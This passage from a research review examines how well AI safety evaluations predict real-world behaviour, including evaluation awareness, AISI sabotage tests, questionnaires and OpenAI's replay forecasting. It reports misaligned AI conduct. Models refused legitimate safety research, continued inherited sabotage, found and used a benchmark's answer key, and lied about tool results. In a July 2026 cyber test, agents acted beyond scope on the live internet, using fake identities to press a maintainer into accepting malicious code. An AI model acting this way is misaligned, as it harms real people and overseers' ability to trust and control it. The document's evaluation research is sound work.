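Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases in March 2026 and collected a few missing answers later. Each case had one of four levels of urgency, and the chatbots received it as a single message containing all the relevant facts. The researchers defined the four levels in a system prompt and asked the chatbots to choose one. In 415 answers to emergency cases, the chatbots chose too low a level 23 times, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours.

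Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required, and accuracy on cases that needed an assessment within a week was 19.6%. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases. Judging systems by their under-triage rate alone can therefore favour one that sends nearly everyone to hospital.

The study also included a paired test of format, in which a different system prompt left out the four levels and asked the chatbots for a one-sentence recommendation. They recommended immediate care in 96.2% of emergencies, slightly more than when they chose a level. Free text had sharply increased under-triage in the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but it did not do so here. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for the timing of any medical assessment, which left less room for the conditional plans that the judges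 in the replication had to reduce to a letter.

The 5.5% rate is not a corrected version of the 51.6% rate, because the cases, products and instructions differ. A language model generated the psychiatric cases to fit chosen levels of urgency, which may have made the emergencies easier to recognise than early DKA. The messages were also long, with a median of 564 words, and were designed to be complete. Three of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant and paid for the doctors' ratings. The UK AI Security Institute's grant scheme funded the study itself.

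*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found intermediate rates of under-triage on a benchmark of patients' questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). These rates again depend as much on the choice of questions as on the models.

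### What the dispute leaves standing

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health could recommend waiting in a case that three doctors considered an emergency. Their finding about suicide warnings is probably stronger, because it doesn't depend on a letter or a judge. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with a link to a crisis line when a user described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message had no laboratory results, and in none when the researchers added normal results. Across seven scenarios, each with two versions, it appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases. The template may have affected whether the banner appeared, but a user could easily mention suicidal thoughts and test results in the same message, so the failure is relevant to real use.

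The 51.6% figure can't be used as the rate, or as a lower bound on the rate, for emergencies in ordinary use. The replication doesn't provide a better estimate, and its range of 17% to 50% comes from models other than ChatGPT Health. OpenAI is in the best position to estimate the real rate because it can sample actual conversations, but someone would still have to find out what happened to the patients.

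Researchers could make a smaller improvement without OpenAI's data. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripted conversations, in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance. If a chatbot asks a DKA patient for a ketone reading, the script supplies it, and the evaluators score the advice that follows. Every system would receive the same facts on request, so the test would keep much of the control Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted while allowing the questions their template ruled out. The script would also have to withhold some facts until the chatbot asked for them. Otherwise, the test would still miss the problem in the headache example, where the patient never mentioned the important detail and the chatbot didn't ask.

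## Agent tests rewritten to resemble real work

The forced letter in the triage tests could change a model's answer whether or not the model could tell it was in a study. Other artificial details matter because they can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Suppose a model has to sort the inbox of an invented company, and every email arrived at exactly 9:00. The times don't affect the task, but the model may recognise from them that somebody made the inbox up, and behave more carefully than usual. This problem, called evaluation awareness, is especially awkward for tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, because evaluators often want to know whether an agent would do something it has reason to hide.

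Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the effect as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts, $P_T$, minus its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use, $P_D$:

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and a developer claims that the real rate is at most 10%. If other evidence puts $ED$ at −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. Combining results from tests and real use doesn't reveal the difference either, unless the evaluator reports them separately. A model that always misbehaves in tests and never in use has the same 50% average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

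There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed models' reasoning about their situation, and less common when they introduced reasoning about an evaluation. Recognising a test can also spoil it as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that a question came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

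### Sabotage tests set inside an AI company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It simulated this work with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's actions, such as the contents of a file the target opens.

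Each scenario combines four choices: the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the research would change the target itself or a different model, and whether the target works alone or with a user. For example, the target might have to write training data that makes a model with its own name less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the research by writing the data badly.

By default, the auditor often produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and built an imitation of the agent with similar tools and a detailed system prompt. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which they call Opus 4.5 Preview.

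The tests found no sabotage. A model judge flagged a few runs, but people who reviewed a sample of these found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, however. This behaviour, at least, also occurs outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI staff with their own research, once when asked to format descriptions of these scenarios.

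Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real, so they don't measure how often a model acted on its suspicion.

Souly and colleagues also asked the Claude models directly. They showed a model two records of agent work and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation, or they asked it at the end of a single record whether that had been one. The real records came from AISI staff using Claude Code. The results depended on the task:

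- When the simulation reproduced ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell it from real use. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, chose correctly in 62% of pairs, and most scored below the 50% expected from guessing.
- When the simulation ran the sabotage scenarios, all of them could tell it from real use. They often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

This separates awareness that comes from the environment, such as fake-looking tool results, from awareness that comes from the task. The imitation of Claude Code mostly dealt with the environment, which is part of the processing gap. The suspicious tasks belong to the population gap, and better software can't remove them. Souly and colleagues point out that these tasks would do no harm if they were equally common in real use, since models would be just as suspicious then. That is correct, but they also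 say that models probably don't do such high-stakes work yet, so the condition probably doesn't hold at present.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round that used 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Again, no model sabotaged research spontaneously, and all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

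In a hypothetical example, a model never sabotages research in 297 scenarios, each counted as one independent run. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its sabotage rate. But if the model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and never sabotages research when it does, only about 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its sabotage rate in that condition is about 9.5%. If it recognises every scenario, the runs give no upper bound for that condition.

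In another stress test, AISI gave each model a task history in which another model had already started sabotaging the work, then checked whether the new model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Three of the models can therefore take part in sabotage, but these rates don't measure how often any of the models would do so in real use, because an agent may rarely inherit such a history and AISI says the link between continuing sabotage and starting it is unclear.

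### Recognition without mention

A low rate of mentions of being tested doesn't by itself show that a test is realistic. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested in the AISI scenarios, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning, and it writes little when it uses tools. The procedure can also hide mentions, because the auditor may go back to an earlier point and try again if the target becomes suspicious. This leaves fewer mentions in the final version of the conversation, so Souly and colleagues report the rate across all versions as well as in the final one.

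Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may not show that the model recognized a test. Anthropic has looked for signs of recognition in models' internal activity, using a method that translates the activity into words. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Opus 4.7 mentioned a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much recognition goes unmentioned.

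Asking a model directly can overstate its awareness, because the question prompts it to look for clues it might otherwise have ignored. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore treat the rate of spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to recognise a test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. For the newest models the two figures are far apart, and neither measures whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

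### Making simulated work more natural

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training, and suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues worked on the first, trying two ways to make Petri more realistic.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a second copy of the target suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses whichever version seems more natural. In the main setting, the auditor writes four drafts in parallel, revises each twice, and continues with the winning draft. The other technique, DISH, runs the target inside a real agent framework, such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tools match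 those in deployment.

The main measure is the realism win rate, which is how often the target picks a test transcript as more realistic when comparing it with a real one. A rate of 50% would mean that it picked each equally often. The table shows the effect of critique refinement on 147 to 149 scenarios. The last column gives the change in a score for how concerning the target's behaviour was.

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
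|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

Mentions of a test also became rarer, though GPT-5.5 had made very few to begin with. The gains in realism are probably somewhat inflated, because the same model chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts. The fall in mentions is better evidence, since two other models scored those. Opus 4.8 still rated the real transcript as more realistic 93% of the time.

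Measured behaviour changed along with recognition, but recognition may not have caused the change, because the revisions also altered what happened in the tests. Requests became less blunt and built up more gradually, and the conversations grew longer. In ordinary Petri tests, GPT-5.5 got much of its score from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after it found documented wrongdoing and was ordered to stand down. The revised tests no longer combined those two events, and GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning.

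A model that never reacts to signs of a test could produce these results just by responding to different requests. Some revised tests had also drifted from their original purpose, especially for GPT-5.5, whose score for keeping to the instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Its concerning behaviour still decreased in the tests that kept to their purpose, so drift does not fully explain the decrease.

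DISH is closer to a paired test because it mainly changes the software around the target. On 24 coding scenarios, it raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The smaller gains for three other models could have been due to chance. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models but fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while mentions of a test stayed about the same. Adding critique refinement cut Opus 4.7's score for mentioning a test from 0.31 to 0.01. A framework can apparently change an agent's behaviour without making it less likely to mention a test. Gringras similarly found that scaffolds can change benchmark scores.

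Ahlqvist and colleagues also started tests with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, which removes the suspicious tasks. With either technique, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%. Souly and colleagues had more encouraging, near-chance results on ordinary tasks, but with older models and different simulations. Tests that replay real conversations come closer to real use, with awareness rates near those in production traffic.

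More realism can also make a model look safer. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind found that measured sabotage by Gemini agents fell to nearly zero when they made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges towards misbehaviour. The nudges may have caused the earlier sabotage, or the agents may have become better at hiding it. The first explanation seems more natural, but the result doesn't establish it because the researchers changed the realism and the nudges together.

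An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between realism and a wider search. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that letting the auditor try more approaches uncovered more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did on a similar budget, but in less realistic conversations. The wider search is a reasonable choice for an existence claim. Realism matters more when an evaluator wants to infer good behaviour in use from good behaviour in a test.

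### Questionnaires about what an agent would do

Simulating an agent's work is expensive, and many safety tests just describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are weak evidence about agents built on the same model. In the paper's example, the model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files, and that it could secretly copy itself. It must then answer the question, "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?"

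An agent in that situation would receive a fire safety policy, a folder of deployment files, some chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email about a new model version. None of these would mention that the agent could copy itself or that it faced a moral choice. The agent would have to work out for itself that it was about to be replaced.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two cases:

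- Inputs: a questionnaire states the relevant facts briefly, while an agent has to find them among a great deal of other material.
- Outputs: the model usually picks from a few listed actions, while an agent builds its own plan out of many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- Interaction: a questionnaire normally ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
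- Internal processing: agent software adds memory and prompts for planning, which can change the model's reasoning.

An answer can predict what the agent does only if it stays the same across all four. The inference also assumes that models can accurately report how they would behave, but small changes in wording often change these reports. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that without evidence for these assumptions, the questionnaires lack construct validity as safety tests.

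In the most relevant studies cited, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. In another, a misaligned model behaved well in chat tests after standard safety training, but not in agentic tasks. Some of the other evidence cited is weaker because it shows a change in ability rather than values. For example, tools raised one model's accuracy on questions about dates to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools.

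The best reply is that a questionnaire doesn't have to resemble a situation to predict behaviour in it. A personality questionnaire doesn't resemble a party, but its extraversion score is useful if people who score high are in fact more outgoing. Models might likewise rank in roughly the same order on questionnaires and as agents, even if every model behaves worse as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether answers carry over is an open empirical question. They also exempt from their criticism questionnaires that claim to measure something else, such as how well a model predicts people's moral judgements.

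This reply could justify some comparisons between models, but only after someone runs the same models through both kinds of test and correlates the scores, as Agnihotri and colleagues did with artificial and real weather. It gives much less support to claims about bounds or rates. If models misbehave more as agents, a questionnaire that finds no misbehaviour doesn't set an upper limit on what an agent will do.

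### The 122 runs of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

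In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused real-world harm.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) said the incidents had happened under reduced safeguards that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". In a statement that Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* quotes from Reuters, Anthropic thanked AISI and called for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely. It did not contest the findings. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. The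 Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* argues that this charge is harder to make against a government body.

AISI also says that the test conditions don't reflect how the public gets these models, and that it chose them to measure the models' maximum capability. It names several things that may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope, and AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. However, in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

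The runs strongly support the claim that agents can behave this way, because they involved real people. Most agent tests leave open whether the agent would have done the same to real people. Given the objection about ordinary deployment, the claim covers only agents with open internet access and no classifiers. That excludes the public products, but AISI warns that similar harm could arise where agents work in internal research or with privileged access.

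The same runs can't provide a rate for ordinary use. Ten of the 122 runs is 8.2%, but that figure doesn't carry over because most users don't set agents hacking challenges, and the products run with their filters on. The figure isn't a reliable rate even for AISI's own set-up, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions came mainly from this one chain of activity, so repeating the 122 runs without that first agent might have produced far fewer actions.

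This also weakens the comparison between the two models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a gap this large in Sol's favour only about 2% of the time. But agents built on one another's work, and OpenAI reports that Sol's out-of-scope run used access that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. The results give reason to suspect that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour in this challenge, but they don't support an estimate of how much more.

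In a hacking exercise, an agent that thinks its targets are simulated may see no reason to hold back. Evaluation awareness could therefore make its behaviour worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations from tests that should have been offline. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped.

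AISI researchers later recreated the July challenge in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

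This supports the case against questionnaires, since the same model gave a sound answer about a situation and acted badly in it. It doesn't prove the agent knew it was doing harm while it acted, because a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it had overlooked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right when the agent has no good reason to believe it is in a simulation, because it could make the same mistake outside a test. If an agent correctly identifies a simulation and attacks an invented person, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one.

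## Replaying real conversations to forecast a model's failures

A company that runs a popular chatbot can test new models on its users' past conversations instead of inventing realistic tasks. OpenAI does this with Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026. The method replays real conversations with a new model writing the last reply, and counts how often that model misbehaves. Once the model is in use, OpenAI can compare this forecast with the real rate. Few safety tests are checked this way, so the results are unusually direct evidence on whether processed inputs can support claims about real-world rates of misbehaviour.

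### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message, and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the reply instead.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then use a model judge with fixed instructions to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
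5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2, the forecast for a type of failure is how often that failure occurs in GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's users, written $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$. It is a forecast of $r(5.4)$, the rate measured once GPT-5.4 is in use.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others cover deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

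### What the replay leaves out

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the developer interface (API) and the coding agent Codex. The check after release has the same exclusions. A good match between forecast and outcome is therefore evidence about this part of ChatGPT's traffic, but little evidence about business customers or people who upload documents.

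OpenAI also removes names and other identifying details, which can affect the results. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document published with the model), OpenAI reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts and suspected that removing these details was causing false alarms. For example, a model that receives a letter with the names missing might fill them in.

Without the later turns, the replay can't show how a user would have responded to the new model. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. Simulating users is also hard. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares programs that imitate the users of coding agents. One of its settings has three imitated replies in a row, because in a replay each reply builds on the simulator's own earlier ones.

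Finally, the replay does not preserve the state of the model's tools from the original conversation. A web search repeated weeks later may return different pages, and a file the user was editing may have changed.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI already had another way to predict whether a new model would be safer. Its hard-prompt tests consist of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the harmful-content categories, so there were 27 changes in rate to predict over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes correctly, and the hard prompts predicted 7.

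The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 larger changes, and the replay was right each time. Three of those five concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the hard prompts on that topic, so the scores were tied, and Williams and colleagues counted ties as misses. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

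The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a headline result of 92%. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts.

The exact rates were harder to predict. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, chosen to include both good and bad forecasts. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

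| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
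| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast a rate about 85% below GPT-5.2's measured rate, but the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. This 21-fold error was the largest. The replay was much more accurate on lying about tools, where its forecast nearly matched the real threefold rise.

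Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

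### Beating the previous model's rate

The cheapest possible forecast is that a new model will fail as often as the last one did. Williams and colleagues preregistered a test of whether the replay does better. If the judge finds $K$ failures in $N$ real replies, a forecast rate $p$ receives the score

$$NLL = -[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)]$$

divided by $N$. This is the negative log-likelihood, and it is lower when the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The replay scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test found no advantage.

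The average depends heavily on a few categories, because this score gives more weight to common failures. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which hurt the replay's score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. The replay's success on lying about tools nearly offset that loss. A score that treated equal ratios equally could have changed the result of the comparison, but the registered test did not use one.

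They also preregistered a comparison with the hard prompts. They converted hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. This baseline is fairly weak, because three points are very few for a line and OpenAI says in its system cards that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. The replay scored better in six of nine categories.

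The published results come from three stages of the work, and the table gives the p-value for each. A low value is evidence that the replay was better.

| Stage | Against the previous rate | Against the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from 20 April, after an update to the method | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

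The researchers updated the replay after GPT-5.4 was in use, to make it more realistic. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, the day after they registered the new forecasts. That protects against tuning the forecasts to the outcomes, but only the March forecasts were made before release, and those did not significantly beat either alternative. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered and doesn't mention the update.

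After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their analysis that had both favoured the replay. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected both mistakes and say that the final result against the hard prompts should not count as confirmatory. Disclosing this makes the paper more credible, but the remaining evidence that the replay has an advantage is quite weak.

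The best argument for the replay is that it usually predicted large changes better than the previous rate did. It was closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. Developers care most about large changes, since repeating the old rate can never predict one. But they don't know beforehand which categories will change, so they also have to accept false alarms in the stable ones.

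### Separating the test environment from the conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the product, or because the new model's users hold different conversations from the old model's. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

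The first factor on the right compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in the product and in the replay, so any difference beyond chance comes from the test environment. The second factor keeps the model and the environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations. These factors are the processing gap and the population gap, respectively, expressed as ratios. The scoring gap does not appear because the same judge scores everything.

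Suppose a failure occurs 12 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives a rate of 6, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 9. The replay environment halves the measured rate, and using the older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 9 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight there. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the product's, which they say they have since fixed.

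This is encouraging, because a company can repair its test software but can't control what its users ask. Vafa and colleagues object that people choose their questions according to what a model can do. If that effect had been strong here, conversations with GPT-5.2 would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.4, but they were a fairly good one.

The evidence covers only a modest upgrade, though. The researchers measured outcomes 7 to 21 days after release, before many users had had much time to discover what the new model could do. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would work for a model with substantially new abilities or tools. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

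### Whether the model notices the replay

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and decided whether it was a test. Model judges also checked whether GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and whether it considered how somebody might grade or monitor the model.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
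|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The conventional tests included coding problems, mathematics competitions and tests for deception. The model recognised many of them as tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. On all three measures, the replay was far closer to real use than to these tests.

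Awareness was slightly lower in the replay than in real use. One commenter in an online discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper suggested that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that these are more common in real use. If so, the replay may look unusually natural partly because it lacks some of them.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model instead continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment doesn't test whether it might notice the change of style. Low awareness also doesn't guarantee accurate rates, since the calculator-hacking forecast was badly wrong for reasons that apparently had little to do with awareness.

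### Simulated tools for coding agents

Missing tool state matters much more for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They replayed about 120,000 recorded Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4 at the last turn of each task.

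The simulator could consult four sources: the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only connections to network services. For example, if the new model ran a command that the old one had also run, the simulator could return the recorded result. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real and simulated endings of each task and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra sources and 49.5% when it had all four.

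The researchers had improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool. Still, a result near 50% means only that this judge could not tell the difference. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that a judge based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The model under test had changed too, so a better judge is only one possible reason for the new result.

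Comparing behaviour is more relevant than comparing appearance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI's announcement). OpenAI later used the method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI says it found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. The forecast was a useful success, but some of the replayed tasks came from early internal use of Sol itself, so the forecast and the monitoring results are not entirely independent.

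### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside evaluators can't use ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models to estimate how often each would misbehave. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the one with the lower estimate did misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would be right in 50%.

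*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail and uses five models. WildChat replays brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, even though no conversation from 2023 could have already contained it. But the estimates varied widely, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were also about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools. The old conversations are a poor match for agent and tool use, since about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

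External evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some forms of deception are hard to recognise without it. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for these categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The largest increase was for estimates of concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, since Petri uses staged scenarios of serious misconduct and WildChat consists of everyday requests. Both may measure some general quality of the models, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI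 judge may favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### OpenAI's own data and judges

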